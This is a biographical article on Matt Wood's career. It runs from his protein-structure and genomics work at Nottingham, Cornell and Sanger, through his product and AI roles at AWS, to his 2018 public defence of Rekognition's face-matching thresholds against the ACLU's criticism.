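# Matt Wood: from genomics research to AI leadership at AWS and PwC

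## Scientific training and genome sequencing before AWS

Matt Wood is a British bioinformatician, a scientist who uses computing to store and analyse biological data such as DNA and protein sequences. He became one of the main public voices on artificial intelligence at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing, storage and software over the internet. He is now AWS's chief AI and technology officer, and gave the closing keynote of its re:Invent conference in that role on 3 December 2026, as Mzekandaba reported in *AI is expanding ambition, says AWS tech chief* (2026).

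Before AWS, Wood worked in research in Nottingham, then in New York, then at a genome centre outside Cambridge. The record of those years is mostly scientific papers, which help establish what he did because they give dates, co-authors and usually a measured result. They are a poorer guide to how much of the work was his, especially as his teams grew larger.

### Predicting protein structure at Nottingham

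Wood attended medical school at the University of Nottingham and then took a PhD there, according to *Dr. Matt Wood*, a speaker's page from a 2013 event at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. The page is the fullest early account of his education. In *London Calling*, the blog post that introduced him to AWS customers, Wood wrote that he "once trained as a medical doctor". None of his biographies lists a medical degree.

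Jonathan Hirst, a computational chemist, supervised Wood's doctorate on protein secondary structure. A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape on which much of its function depends. The sequence is fairly easy to read, but finding the shape by experiment is slow. Secondary structure consists of the few regular local forms that stretches of the chain take within the fold, chiefly the coiled alpha helix and the extended beta strand, with turns between them. If researchers could locate these from the sequence alone, they would, as the Biophysical Society's *Protein Structure Prediction* puts it, "only" have to pack the pieces together. Imperial College London's *Secondary Structure Prediction methods and links* recommends predicting secondary structure for proteins that have no relative of known structure to serve as a model.

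Wood and Hirst used machine learning, in which software learns a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. They used a neural network, a set of simple connected units that each multiply their inputs by adjustable weights, add them up and pass on a number. In secondary structure prediction, the inputs typically describe one residue and its neighbours along the chain, and the outputs are scores for helix, strand and "coil" (everything else). Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the known structures of example proteins.

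The usual training method at the time was back-propagation. The designer decides in advance how many hidden units to place between inputs and outputs, and the algorithm works the error backwards from the outputs, adjusting all the weights together. This can be slow. A cascade-correlation network starts with no hidden units. The algorithm first fits the direct connections from inputs to outputs as well as it can. When the error stops falling, it trains a candidate unit separately, choosing weights that make the unit's output correlate as strongly as possible with the remaining error. It then freezes those weights, adds the unit to the network and refits the connections to the outputs. Each new candidate receives the original inputs plus the output of every unit already installed, hence the name "cascade". The network grows until another unit no longer helps.

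The University of Nottingham's *Publications co-authored with Matthew Wood* lists two papers. The first, *Predicting Protein Secondary Structure by Cascade-Correlating Neural Networks* (2004), is a two-page paper with a modest result. Wood and Hirst found that a network that grows during training reached an accuracy comparable to back-propagation in less training time.

The second, *Protein Secondary Structure Prediction with Dihedral Angles* (2005), was more ambitious. Dihedral angles measure how far a protein's backbone twists around the bonds on either side of each residue's central carbon atom. Helices and strands have characteristic twists, so predicting either the angles or the structure helps predict the other. Wood and Hirst's method, DESTRUCT, is iterative. A first round of cascade-correlation networks predicts both the structure and the angles, and the next round takes those predictions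 as extra inputs and predicts both again.

The measure of success was Q3, the number of residues with the correct label divided by the number of all residues, with three labels to choose from. Take a ten-residue stretch, with H for helix, E for strand and C for coil:

```
actual:     H H H H C C E E E C
predicted:  H H H C C C E E E E
```

The fourth and tenth labels are wrong, so Q3 is 8/10, or 80%. (A program that predicted "helix" every time would score 40% here, so the real baseline is above zero.) DESTRUCT scored 79.4% on a set of 513 proteins. It scored 80.7% on the target proteins from CASP4 (2000) and 81.7% on those from CASP5 (2002), two rounds of a recurring contest in which groups predict structures that are not yet public. The structures from both rounds were public by 2005, so these scores are best read as benchmark results rather than a blind test.

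Hirst's group kept working on the problem. In a later Nottingham thesis, *Data mining techniques for protein sequence analysis*, Hamby (2010) predicted the same kind of backbone angles with a different learning method, support vector regression. Deep learning eventually overtook this family of techniques, and Edmunds, in a later thesis, describes the prediction of single-chain structures as "essentially solved" after 2020.

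Sources describe Wood's doctorate differently. Grafiati's *Dissertations / Theses on the topic 'Protein structure prediction'* lists his thesis as "Protein secondary structure prediction", dated 2005, and links to the British Library's catalogue. Wood called the degree a PhD in bioinformatics when he joined AWS, and so did ITIF in 2013. AWS's *Matt Wood* and Milken Institute's *Matt Wood*, both from his time as a vice president responsible for AI, give it as a PhD in machine learning. So do PwC's *Matt Wood* and Cohesity's *Dr. Matt Wood*, the latter from 2026. The AWS and Milken texts are nearly identical, so they amount to one statement.

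Both labels seem fair, since the two papers took their question from biology and their method from machine learning, though the newer label also suits his newer job. A profile at The Org, a website of company organisation charts, gives a third version, "PhD in Medicine", which fits neither the thesis nor the papers and probably combines medical school and the doctorate. ITIF's statement that he published "several articles" on structure prediction is also a little loose, as Hirst's list has two.

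### Biomedical search in New York

After Nottingham, Wood became a postdoctoral fellow at Weill Cornell Medical College in New York. According to ITIF, he worked there on bioinformatics, new ways of handling large databases, and text mining, the extraction of information from written documents. One product of this period was Twease, a search engine for medical literature that Wood, Kevin Dorff and Fabien Campagne entered in a public evaluation in 2006.

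The evaluation was the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs so that research groups can test their search systems on the same documents and questions. NIST's *Proceedings* (2006) describe that year's genomics task, in which systems had to search 162,259 full-text biomedical articles for passages that answered 28 questions. Expert judges decided which passages were relevant.

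Twease was open-source, and its distinguishing feature was query expansion, which added synonyms and word variants to the user's search terms. MDWiki's *Twease* mentions a slider that let users choose how much expansion they wanted. Some research groups had found that expansion improved their searches, while others had found that it made them worse.

Dorff, Wood and Campagne offered an explanation for why adding related terms to a query can worsen search results. BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents, adds up a score for each query word that a document contains. If a query contains many near-synonyms for one idea, a document can score highly on that idea alone, even if it matches nothing else in the query. They compared BM25 with minimal interval semantics, which looks for short stretches of text that satisfy the query as a whole. As they added more related terms, BM25's results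 deteriorated easily, while the interval method remained robust. To trace the cause, they applied an experimental design from genetics to the scoring formula. In genetics, a researcher using this design damages an organism with one mutation and then looks for a second that repairs the damage.

Twease's scores were respectable. TREC used mean average precision, which rises as a system places relevant items nearer the top of its list and reaches 1 for a perfect ranking. Twease's best official run scored 0.30 at finding the right documents, slightly above the median, and an unofficial run with a moderate amount of expansion scored 0.32. York University (0.3365) and the University of California, Berkeley (0.35) did better. Twease did better than both at finding the right passage within an article, scoring 0.052 against 0.035 for Berkeley and 0.0197 for York, with a median of 0.028. All of these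 passage scores are low, which reflects how hard the new task was.

Wood later told AWS readers that he had built "web-scale search engines" at Cornell. Twease was on the web, but it searched MEDLINE, an index of the medical literature that is much smaller than the web. The TREC paper does not identify any other engine he may have meant. As at Nottingham, the team was small enough (three authors) that his part cannot have been trivial, though the author list does not show who did what.

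### Ensembl and the Sanger sequencing facility

Back in Britain, Wood joined the Wellcome Trust Sanger Institute at Hinxton, about ten miles south of Cambridge. He first worked on Ensembl, a joint project of Sanger and the neighbouring European Bioinformatics Institute. Ensembl is a genome browser that marks where genes and other features lie in a species' raw sequence and lets researchers view the result online. *Ensembl 2007*, one of the project's annual papers, reported that the number of genomes had grown from 15 to 33 in a year. By October 2007, according to *Ensembl 2008* (2007), the browser fully supported 35 species and had preliminary support for six more.

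ITIF credits Wood with code and new features for Ensembl. Neither *Ensembl 2006* (Birney, Andrews and colleagues) nor *Ensembl 2009* (Hubbard, Aken and colleagues, 2009) lists him as an author. This is consistent with a short stay between the two papers and does not measure his contribution. The species counts may also explain why a later biography, The Org's *Matt Wood*, lists "genome sequencing (of over 40 species)" among his work at Sanger, since 35 and six add up to 41. If the figure comes from that total, it refers to genomes that Ensembl displayed and annotated, which is different from sequencing them.

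He then moved to the sequencing facility as head of production software. The institute had just adopted new machines that read DNA far faster than its old ones. In July 2008, the Sanger Institute announced in *Fifteen human genomes each week* that it had read a trillion letters of genetic code in just over six months, the equivalent of 300 human genomes. The machines were producing more than 50 terabytes of quality-filtered data a week, and every two minutes they generated as much sequence as the international databases had received in their first five years.

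Wood described the operation in *Life in Data*, a chapter he wrote with Blackburne for *Beautiful Data*, a 2009 collection of essays by people who work with data. The chapter opens by describing DNA as a "schema-less, fault-tolerant database", then discusses how sequence is produced and interpreted. A passage from the chapter in O'Reilly's *Fighting the Data Deluge* describes a facility with over 35 Illumina sequencing machines. It served all the institute's researchers and their collaborators, and demand was "extremely high".

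The facility kept this in order with Sequencescape, a set of project management tools. Scientists used it to plan their experiments, and administrators used it to plan capacity. A small in-house team wrote it in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building web applications quickly, and researchers reached it through the institute's internal network. The technology was ordinary. The hard part of such software is keeping track of which project a sample belongs to, how the laboratory prepared it, which machine read it and when, whether the run passed its quality checks and where the resulting files are. An error in any of these records can leave a good sequence attached to the wrong patient or species.

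Accounts of Wood's role in the platform differ but are compatible. He wrote that he "helped build" it, ITIF described him as "part of the team" that deployed it, and according to The Org's biography he led the engineering team. The bioinformatician Manuel Corpas, writing at the time and with no reason to flatter him, called him a newly established group leader at Sanger in February 2009. Wood's seniority is therefore well attested, but there is little good evidence of who designed or wrote which parts of the platform.

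Later introductions of Wood have sometimes credited him with work on the Human Genome Project, but that project finished in 2003, when he was still a doctoral student in Nottingham predicting the shapes of proteins. Sanger had sequenced about a third of the human genome, so the introductions may have credited him with work the institute did before he arrived. The 1000 Genomes Project, a catalogue of human genetic variation, is a much better fit. It began in January 2008, and Sanger had supplied more than half of its data by that July. The Org's biography also lists the Cancer Genome Atlas, an American programme. It may have confused the Atlas with the International Cancer Genome Consortium, in which the Sanger Institute claimed a leading part and which Wood's own chapter mentions. The Allen Institute's biography of him lists the Atlas too, but the wording is so similar that it was probably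 copied from the same text and adds no independent support.

### The case for renting computers

A facility producing 50 terabytes of data a week needs somewhere to store it. In *Cloud computing*, an editorial for the journal *Bioinformatics*, Bateman and Wood (2009) suggested that scientists might use the cloud, renting computing and storage on demand instead of owning the machines. Alex Bateman was Wood's colleague at Sanger.

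Bateman and Wood used the 1000 Genomes Project as their example. They expected it to end up with about one terabyte of finished data, but processing the data had taken about 100 terabytes of working disk. The data also had to reach the processors quickly enough, the machines needed power and cooling, outside researchers needed access, and restoring the data from backup tape might take years. Bateman and Wood thought these problems could be solved, but they complained that solving them one by one kept people from their research. They pointed out that programmers handle such problems with abstraction layers, tools that let people use something without thinking about how it works. One of their examples was Rails, the framework Sequencescape was built on. In their view, the cloud would hide the workings of hardware in the same way.

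The figures are good evidence that the burden was real. The argument from that burden to the cloud is an analogy, and its weak point is that data must still travel over a network to reach rented disks. In 2010 the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) calculated that the 1000 Genomes data, by then 50 terabytes, would take more than 4.6 days to download at a typical speed of one gigabit per second. Sanger had been producing that much every week in 2008, so sending it all to a rented data centre would have kept such a line busy for about two-thirds of the time. The argument was far stronger for small laboratories that wanted to analyse data already in the cloud, and NHGRI presented the cloud as a possible answer for them.

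Wood had also been promoting the idea in person. Corpas first heard of cloud computing through an email in which Wood announced a Cloud Computing Group in Cambridge. He went to a meeting at the university's Centre for Mathematical Sciences, where the audience included Sanger's director of IT, one of Ensembl's software coordinators and people from several local start-ups. Simone Brunozzi of Amazon was one of the speakers. Corpas was struck that Amazon would not disclose how many processors it had.

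He came away doubtful because he thought the prices could add up for genomics research and had yet to see a rigorous test of the cloud using BLAST, the field's standard program for comparing sequences. His larger objection was cultural. Bioinformatics had developed around open-source software, and earlier attempts to make money from the human genome, such as Celera Genomics's, had not done well. He did not expect the technology to be widely adopted unless people could contribute to it, learn openly about its failures as well as its successes, and use it for free.

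A reader replied below the post that the cloud depends on open-source software and encourages it, because commercial programs licensed per processor make no sense on a cluster that grows and shrinks by the hour. The reader doubted that anyone would want Amazon's own management software, since it was probably specific to Amazon's network and free alternatives existed for running a local cluster. The reply deals reasonably well with the programs that scientists run, but it does not address the provider's secrecy or the question of cost, and neither Corpas nor the reader had any prices to compare.

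Wood joined AWS soon afterwards. When he argued for the cloud in the editorial, he was still running software for a genome centre, though he was already in friendly contact with Amazon. According to his biography on The Org, he joined AWS "after building the first genomic analysis pipeline in the cloud". A pipeline here would be a chain of programs that turns raw sequence into results. He may well have built an early one, since Corpas's post suggests the idea was new in early 2009, and Wood was as well placed as anyone in Britain to try it. But checking whether it came before everyone else's would require at least a name and a date for the pipeline, and the biography gives neither. The editorial makes a case for the cloud but does not describe a working system. When Wood introduced himself to AWS customers, who would have had an obvious interest in such a pipeline, he wrote about search engines,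 document management systems and the Sanger sequencing platform, but did not mention it.

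## Roles and products at AWS, 2010 to 2024

Wood joined AWS in mid-2010 and left in October 2024. Conference programmes, news reports and his own slides from those years establish most of his job titles. They show less about what he did between public appearances, because AWS builds its products in large teams and only a few people present them.

### Joining AWS

Wood almost certainly started at AWS in 2010, though accounts of his career give three different years. On 3 July 2010 he wrote "I'm the new Technology Evangelist for Amazon Web Services in Europe" in reply to a thread on a British user group's mailing list, Box's *Introduction and relaunch* (2010). A technology evangelist explains a company's technology to developers and customers in talks and writing. His undated introductory post on the AWS blog, *London Calling*, is from about the second half of June. The blog's archive runs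 in order of posting, and the post comes directly after one with a correction dated 17 June 2010 and a few places after a list of events for that June and July.

The ITIF biography gives 2009 as the year Wood joined Amazon, and the same year for the completion of Sanger's production platform. It may treat his leaving Sanger and his joining Amazon as one event. Wood's introduction also mentions document management systems he built in Cambridge, possibly between the two jobs. The third date, 2008, comes from an EE Times interview reposted in Climateer Investing's *Amazon on AI and Accelerators* (2018). It cannot be right, because Wood was still a group leader at Sanger in February 2009. When he left Amazon, Wood wrote of "15 incredible years", a phrase that CRN's *AWS AI VP And Longtime Innovator Says ‘Farewell To Amazon’* printed alongside a 2010 start date. Counting from June 2010, he was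 there for fourteen years and about four months.

Wood told EE Times that Sanger had no room for more storage and could not get more electrical power to the site without spending tens of millions. He called a friend who had just joined Amazon, and the company gave him $300 of credit in return for a white paper on starting a genomics platform in the cloud. He never finished the paper, but he came away with "religion around cloud computing" and later got a phone call offering him a job at AWS.

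He told this story about a decade later, and some of his numbers seem too high. He remembered 200 extra sequencing machines and several hundred terabytes of data a week. His own 2009 chapter gives a figure of just over 35 machines, and Sanger announced 50 terabytes a week in 2008, though that was after quality filtering, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the story may explain the later claim that he built the first genomic analysis pipeline in the cloud. A trial that used $300 of credit and didn't lead to a paper could easily have left no public record.

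As an evangelist, he gave talks such as *Ahead in the Cloud with Amazon Web Services*, for a BCS internet group in September 2010. The programme of Internetdagarna, a Swedish conference, still listed him under that title in 2011 (*Matt Wood, Technology Evangelist*, 2011). By 22 February 2012, when he gave the talk *A, T, C, G and you* in London (Wood, 2012), he was a "Data Scientist" at AWS. Five weeks later he was talking to the press as its product manager for big data and high-performance computing, a subject he knew from Sanger.

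### Hosting the 1000 Genomes data

On 29 March 2012, AWS and the US National Institutes of Health announced that anyone could use the 1000 Genomes Project's data on AWS. The data set was then 200 terabytes and covered about 1,700 people. Lisa Brooks of the genome institute NHGRI explained in Amazon's press release (2012) that researchers had previously had to download such data from government data centres or wait for discs in the post. AWS now stored the data for free, and researchers paid only for computing. Amazon called the data set "complete" in the release, although the project still had about 900 people to sequence. The final version, which AWS also hosts, covers more than 2,500 people.

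AWS had hosted the project's pilot data since 2010. NHGRI's *1000 Genomes Project data available on Amazon Cloud* (2012) describes the 2012 release as the result of a lengthy collaboration between AWS and the National Center for Biotechnology Information, which had helped distribute the data since 2008. The two had developed systems that could handle the data's file types and sizes.

Wood's recorded part was to explain it. AWS's blog announcement, *The 1000 Genomes Project*, is signed "~ Matt", as were his first AWS post and his mailing-list messages. He also told eWeek, in an interview for *Amazon Cloud to Ease 1000 Genomes Project Disease Research* (2012), that the new data, unlike the pilot data, was "of real biological importance". But the AWS employee quoted in both official releases was Deepak Singh, a principal product manager. Given his background, Wood may well have helped behind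 the scenes, but nothing in these accounts shows him negotiating the deal or building the systems.

The hosting also bears on the debate over whether networks were fast enough for genomics in the cloud. In 2010 Lincoln Stein, of the Ontario Institute for Cancer Research, wrote in the journal *Genome Biology* that bandwidth might well be the biggest obstacle. A typical research institution had a connection of about one gigabit per second, or 125 megabytes per second, but on a good day it could sustain only 5 to 10 megabytes per second across the internet. He calculated that a 100-gigabyte sequencing file would take about a week to transfer at that speed.

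Sundquist, Batzoglou and Sidow, the founders of a company that analysed DNA in the cloud, wrote to the journal that he was out by a factor of about 60. A hundred gigabytes is 100,000 megabytes, so the sum is short:

```
at 10 MB per second:  100,000 / 10 = 10,000 seconds, about 2.8 hours
at  5 MB per second:  100,000 /  5 = 20,000 seconds, about 5.6 hours
```

Stein checked the calculation and conceded a "careless and significant error". His critics had a commercial interest in the question, but anyone can repeat the arithmetic. They concluded that bandwidth was not a problem in most settings where "a modest number of sequencing machines" sent data over a standard network.

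Stein's objection was right about a collection as large as the full 1000 Genomes data set, though not about a single file. A connection running at 10 megabytes per second carries about 6 terabytes a week, and Sanger had been producing 50. The full data set was 2,000 times the size of Stein's example, so downloading it would have taken about 230 days at the faster speed and well over a year at the slower one.

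Keeping the shared data next to the computers avoids that second problem. Someone has to copy the 200 terabytes to AWS once. After that, each researcher sends a program, usually tiny compared with the data, and gets back only the results. A laboratory that wants to compare a new 100-gigabyte file with the whole collection spends a few hours uploading that file.

### From data science to AI

By July 2013 Wood was general manager of data science at AWS, based in Seattle, and led its scientific and technical computing. SiliconANGLE's *AWS Big Data chief talks real time analytics* (2013) gave him the same job title that November, when he summarized the company's latest launches. His slides for a June 2014 keynote in New York, *Field Notes from Expeditions in the Cloud* (Wood, 2014), also used it.

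The slides illustrate the case he was making by then. One example was a drug study that needed 2,000 simulated clinical trials of 56 minutes each. The job took 60 hours on 32 in-house processors, but only 1.2 hours on 2,048 rented ones, at a cost of $336. Both runs use about the same amount of computing, so a customer who pays by the hour can get the answer much sooner for little extra money. This argument is stronger than the analogy with programming tools in his 2009 editorial because it includes a price, but the comparison is incomplete because the slide lists the cost of the in-house run as "???".

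Wood next became general manager of product strategy. He held the post by October 2015, when Darrow (2015) quoted him in *Amazon takes on business intelligence with QuickSight* about a new data-analysis tool for business users. He still held it in July 2016, when he gave the keynote that Sears (2016) summarised in *AWS Summit Santa Clara 2016 Recap*. On 30 November 2016 Andy Jassy, then AWS's chief executive, announced the company's first group of ready-made AI services: Polly, which turns text into speech; Lex, which handles conversation; and Rekognition, which analyses images. Jassy then called Wood on stage to demonstrate them, according to Lowe's (2016) live blog, *AWS re:Invent 2016 Keynote with Andy Jassy*.

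Wood took charge of AI at AWS in late 2016, judging by an April 2018 EE Times article that described him as not quite 18 months into the job. AWSInsider (2017) and VentureBeat (2018) both called him general manager of AI. The earliest sign of a higher rank is CMSWire's report on AWS's December 2019 conference, which called him vice president of AI. In *AWS*, a 2022 TechRadar report on a London event, Khalili called him vice president for analytics, business intelligence and machine learning. According to GeekWire, he became vice president of AI in September 2022.

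His LinkedIn profile, as CRN reported it, gives a simpler history, listing him as vice president of machine learning and business intelligence from 2016 and vice president of AI from 2022. The first date conflicts with several reports from 2016 to 2018 that call him a general manager. The profile probably gives his final rank for the whole period, as LinkedIn profiles often do. The 2019 title is harder to explain. It may be a reporter's abbreviation, or he may have had "AI" in his title, lost it when his job expanded to include analytics, and later regained it.

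### SageMaker, Bedrock and Amazon Q

Much of Wood's public work on AI involved three AWS products. They suit different customers, from those who want to build their own model to those who only want to ask a question.

Amazon launched SageMaker on 29 November 2017 as a service for building, training and deploying machine learning models (Amazon, 2017). To build a model, a developer prepares example data and picks an algorithm in a notebook, a web page that mixes code with its results. Training then fits the model to the examples, often on powerful machines that the developer needs for only a few hours. Deployment puts the trained model on a server, where an application can send it new data and get back a prediction, a step Amazon calls "inference". Developers could already do this on rented machines, but had to set up and connect each part. According to TWIML's *AI in the Cloud at re:Invent*,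 SageMaker supplied the notebooks ready to use and reduced training and deployment to one click each.

Jassy announced SageMaker, and Wood demonstrated it by building a model that recommended music based on people's past choices. MESA quoted him as saying that it removed "most of the muck of machine learning". In SiliconANGLE's *Accessible AI* (2018), he described the aim as spreading a technology that only a few well-funded organisations could use. He was general manager of AI when SageMaker launched, so his connection with it went beyond the demonstration.

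He also presented new SageMaker features on stage in 2019, including one based on SHAP, a method for explaining a model's predictions. SHAP divides the difference between one prediction and the model's average prediction among the inputs, but it does not test whether the prediction is correct. Suppose a lending model predicts a 35% risk of default for one applicant, against an average of 20%. SHAP might attribute 10 percentage points of the difference to existing debt and 8 to missed payments, and subtract 3 for a high income.

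Bedrock, launched in April 2023, is a service for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, code or other content. Its customers mostly use models that someone else has already trained. These are called foundation models because one large model can serve as the base for many applications. Bedrock gives access to Amazon's models and other companies' through one service, according to ITPro's *AWS re:Invent 2023* (2023). An application sends a request that names a model, and AWS runs that model and returns the output. A developer can try a competing model with most of the same code, but needs to test again because the new model may respond differently to the same instructions.

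Wood was already vice president of AI when Bedrock came out. The clearest account of his part in it is *Amazon Reveals Its AI Master Plan*, a Big Technology Podcast interview at AWS's New York summit in which he explained the company's plan to support all AI models instead of betting on one. It is unclear from the interview whether he devised that strategy or only presented it.

Amazon Q is an assistant for people at work. Adam Selipsky, who had succeeded Jassy as chief executive of AWS, announced a preview in November 2023, and general release followed in April 2024. The version for office workers connects to a company's existing systems, about 40 kinds at launch, including Slack, Salesforce and Microsoft 365. It then indexes their contents, as Wood explained in a demonstration that SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. Assistants of this kind typically search the index for passages related to an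 employee's question and give them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. According to GeekWire, Wood also covered access controls, which are essential because any employee could otherwise find out a colleague's salary. A second version, Q Developer, helps programmers write, secure and manage software.

Wood presented Q's features at the preview and announced its general release in an AWS video. GeekWire also described him as involved in the rollout. In surviving coverage, he presented Q more often than either of the other two products, but there is no comparable evidence about who designed it.

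His biographies make broader claims. In 2024 the Milken Institute credited him with "helping to launch" six services: Lambda, Kinesis, SageMaker, DeepRacer, Athena and EMR. EMR, which processes large data sets across many machines, first went on sale in April 2009, more than a year before he joined AWS, so he can only have helped with later versions. The 2026 biography on AWS's author page uses the looser phrase "build, launch, or scale" and adds Bedrock and the data-analysis tool QuickSight.

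Bratin Saha, AWS's vice president and general manager for AI and machine learning from 2018 to 2024, is also credited with work on these products. CRN's *The 5 Biggest AWS Executive Departures Of 2024* (2024) says he helped build the generative AI business through SageMaker, Bedrock and Q. Saha arrived after SageMaker's launch, so his credit there must be for its growth. The Milken biography describes Wood's job as working with customers, partners and AWS's own teams to "drive effective use of AI". Together, the two descriptions suggest that in the later years Saha ran more of the engineering and Wood dealt more with products and customers, so both could have helped with the same service.

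### Departure in 2024

In July 2024 Wood gave the keynote at AWS's New York summit, which SiliconANGLE covered in *Five thoughts from Matt Wood’s keynote at AWS Summit New York* (2024). In October he announced on LinkedIn that he was leaving AWS. An Amazon spokesperson confirmed the departure to GeekWire, which did not report a successor.

A few months earlier, in May, AWS had announced that Matt Garman would replace Selipsky as chief executive. Selipsky left on 3 June, and Saha left the same month. In *One of Amazon's top AI executives is out*, Kim also listed the company's finance chief, marketing chief and head of data centres among those who had left in the previous two years. Kim added that Amazon was drawing less attention for its AI than Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and that Q was seeing "mixed results".

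Wood gave no reason for leaving, and CRN could not reach him. There is no direct evidence that either the new leadership or the competition led to his exit. His post mentioned a "next role" that he would soon announce, so he probably had the PwC job arranged before he left.

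## Public positions on AI risk while at AWS

Between June 2018 and January 2019, Wood signed three posts on AWS's blogs defending Rekognition, the image-analysis service he had demonstrated at its launch. Civil rights groups and academic researchers were criticising the service, chiefly because Amazon sold it to police. As general manager of AI, Wood was speaking for the company, so readers cannot tell from the posts where his own opinions differed. He made specific claims about accuracy and settings, several of which outsiders could check.

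In May 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) accused Amazon of marketing Rekognition to police as a tool of mass surveillance. Wood first responded in AWS's *Some quick thoughts on the public discussion regarding facial recognition*, dated 1 June according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon general manager of artificial intelligence highlights positive uses of Rekognition* (2018). He wrote that there had been no reported police abuse of the service and that AWS's rules barred customers from using it to violate anyone's rights. He opposed banning a technology over potential misuse, noting that people can do harm with computers too. The lack of reports is weak evidence against abuse, because a person whom police stop over a false match may never learn that software was involved.

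### Face matching and the confidence threshold

Rekognition has two functions that were often confused in the dispute, face matching and facial analysis. Police use face matching to identify a person in a picture. The software compares the face with those in a database and gives each pair a similarity score. Facial analysis estimates attributes, such as whether a person appears to be male or female or is wearing glasses, but does not identify anyone.

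In face matching, the confidence threshold is the similarity score above which the system reports a match. Suppose police search for a woman whose old mugshot is in their database, and the three highest scores are these:

```
                    score    at 80%      at 99%
her old mugshot      96%     reported    not reported
stranger A           88%     reported    not reported
stranger B           82%     reported    not reported
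```

With the threshold at 80%, the officers get the right woman and two strangers, but at 99% they get nobody. A higher threshold cuts false matches but misses more true ones. Gizmodo's *Defense of Amazon's Face Recognition Tool Undermined* describes a slide from an Oregon sheriff's office in which a correct match scored only 96.03%, which a 99% threshold would have missed. The score is also not a probability, so a 99% threshold does not mean that 99 matches in 100 are right. *About-Face*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, calls the score a "system-specific scale".

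### The ACLU test

On 26 July 2018 the ACLU published a test of Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition software, in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018). The ACLU built a database of 25,000 public arrest photographs and searched it for every member of Congress, using Rekognition's default threshold of 80%. The test, which cost $12.33, falsely matched 28 of the 535 members with people who had been arrested.

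How bad that is depends on what one divides by:

```
per member searched:  28 / 535              = 5.2%
per comparison:       28 / (535 × 25,000)
                      = 28 / 13,375,000     = about 0.0002%
```

The software very rarely confused one particular face with another. But an officer searches a whole database at once, so the first figure is closer to what police would experience, and it grows with the database. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, had about 350,000 mugshots, according to O'Brien (2019), in *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI*. At the ACLU's rate per comparison, a search of that collection would return 0.73 false matches on average, or nearly three for every four searches. (This is a rough figure, since it assumes similar photographs and the same 80% threshold.)

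Nearly 40% of the false matches, about 11 of 28, were of people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress. If the errors had fallen on members at random, a share that high would turn up only once or twice in a hundred tests, so it is probably not a fluke. The algorithm may have been worse at telling those faces apart, or the arrest photographs may have contained a disproportionate number of people of colour, which would have given members of colour more potential lookalikes. Police databases may well have the same imbalance, in which case innocent people of colour would face more false matches whichever explanation is right.

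Wood replied on 27 July in "Thoughts On Machine Learning Accuracy", which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted as *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). He said that a confidence threshold of 80% suited general uses but not public safety, for which Amazon recommended 99%. Even at 99%, he wrote, police should treat a match as one input among others. GeekWire quoted him as saying that at 80% "we would expect to see false positives". He accepted the ACLU's result but disputed its relevance to police work.

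Amazon had also rerun the test with a different and much larger collection of 850,000 faces. At a 99% threshold its misidentification rate "dropped to zero", Wood wrote, as quoted in CCTV User Group's *Amazon advises 99 per cent facial recognition confidence threshold for law enforcement* (2018), a repost of an Ars Technica story. This is decent evidence that the threshold matters a lot, since a larger collection should produce more false matches. But with zero errors in 535 searches, the true rate could still be up to about 0.6%, or one search in 180. More importantly, the quoted result does not include how many true matches Rekognition would miss at 99%, and a system can avoid false matches by reporting almost nothing.

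The ACLU (2018) replied the same day, saying that Amazon had gone from a default threshold of 80% to recommending 95% and then 99% within 48 hours. This is slightly unfair, because Amazon's first statement had advised police to use "at least 95% or higher", which includes 99%. Still, a police force that set the threshold at 95% would have met that recommendation but not Wood's. The ACLU also found a June 2017 post, which Amazon wrote with the Washington County sheriff's office, that showed how to search arrest photographs with a threshold of 85%. That is harder to reconcile with Wood's statement that Amazon would "continue to recommend" at least 99%.

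Wood compared the threshold to the temperature of an oven. Someone might set it wrong and burn the pizza, but he didn't think that was a reason to get rid of the oven. The comparison leaves out that a false match harms someone who has no control over the setting. Wood thought it "very reasonable" for the government to specify the confidence levels that police must use. The ACLU wanted Congress to impose a moratorium on police use. Its spokesman Abdullah Hasan told Ars Technica that arguing about thresholds avoided the civil rights concerns raised by selling the technology to police at all.

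### How police used it

Wood's defence depended on police following Amazon's advice. In early 2019 the Washington County sheriff's office, the only police customer Amazon had acknowledged, told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." According to POGO, its system showed officers the five closest faces, however low their confidence scores. If the database held only one photograph of the person they wanted, at least four of the five would be wrong.

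The office said it treated the results as leads and that its policy barred officers from taking enforcement action on a lead alone. Wood defended the practice on Twitter, writing that "every lead is reviewed and investigation is 100% human driven". (POGO identifies him only by his job title, general manager of AI at AWS.) His posts had recommended both human review and a 99% threshold, but the office used only human review.

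Doing it that way can be reasonable, because an investigator with no other leads may prefer five faces to none, and a 99% threshold would have excluded the correct match that scored 96.03%. Amazon's documentation allowed lower thresholds for tasks that benefit from more candidates, such as finding missing persons. But an anonymous source told Gizmodo that the office used the software in cases ranging from theft to homicide. Amazon told Gizmodo that a police customer's failure to use 99% was not irresponsible, and declined to say whether it tracked customers' thresholds. So Amazon recommended 99% but did not enforce it, and the ACLU's test at 80% was closer to this customer's practice than Amazon's rerun was.

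Chris Adzima, an analyst at the sheriff's office, told O'Brien that because a person makes the final decision, the computer's bias "is not transferred over into any results". Later critics answered that people tend to trust a computer's output too much, which researchers call automation bias. Neither side gave figures for how often the county's officers rejected incorrect matches.

### The 2019 audit

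The next challenge concerned facial analysis. In January 2019, Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Inioluwa Deborah Raji of the University of Toronto reported in *Actionable Auditing* how well five companies' services classified faces as male or female. Buolamwini had already tested three of the companies with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru in *Gender Shades*, and the new audit measured whether naming them in public had led them to improve. It also added Amazon and a smaller firm, Kairos.

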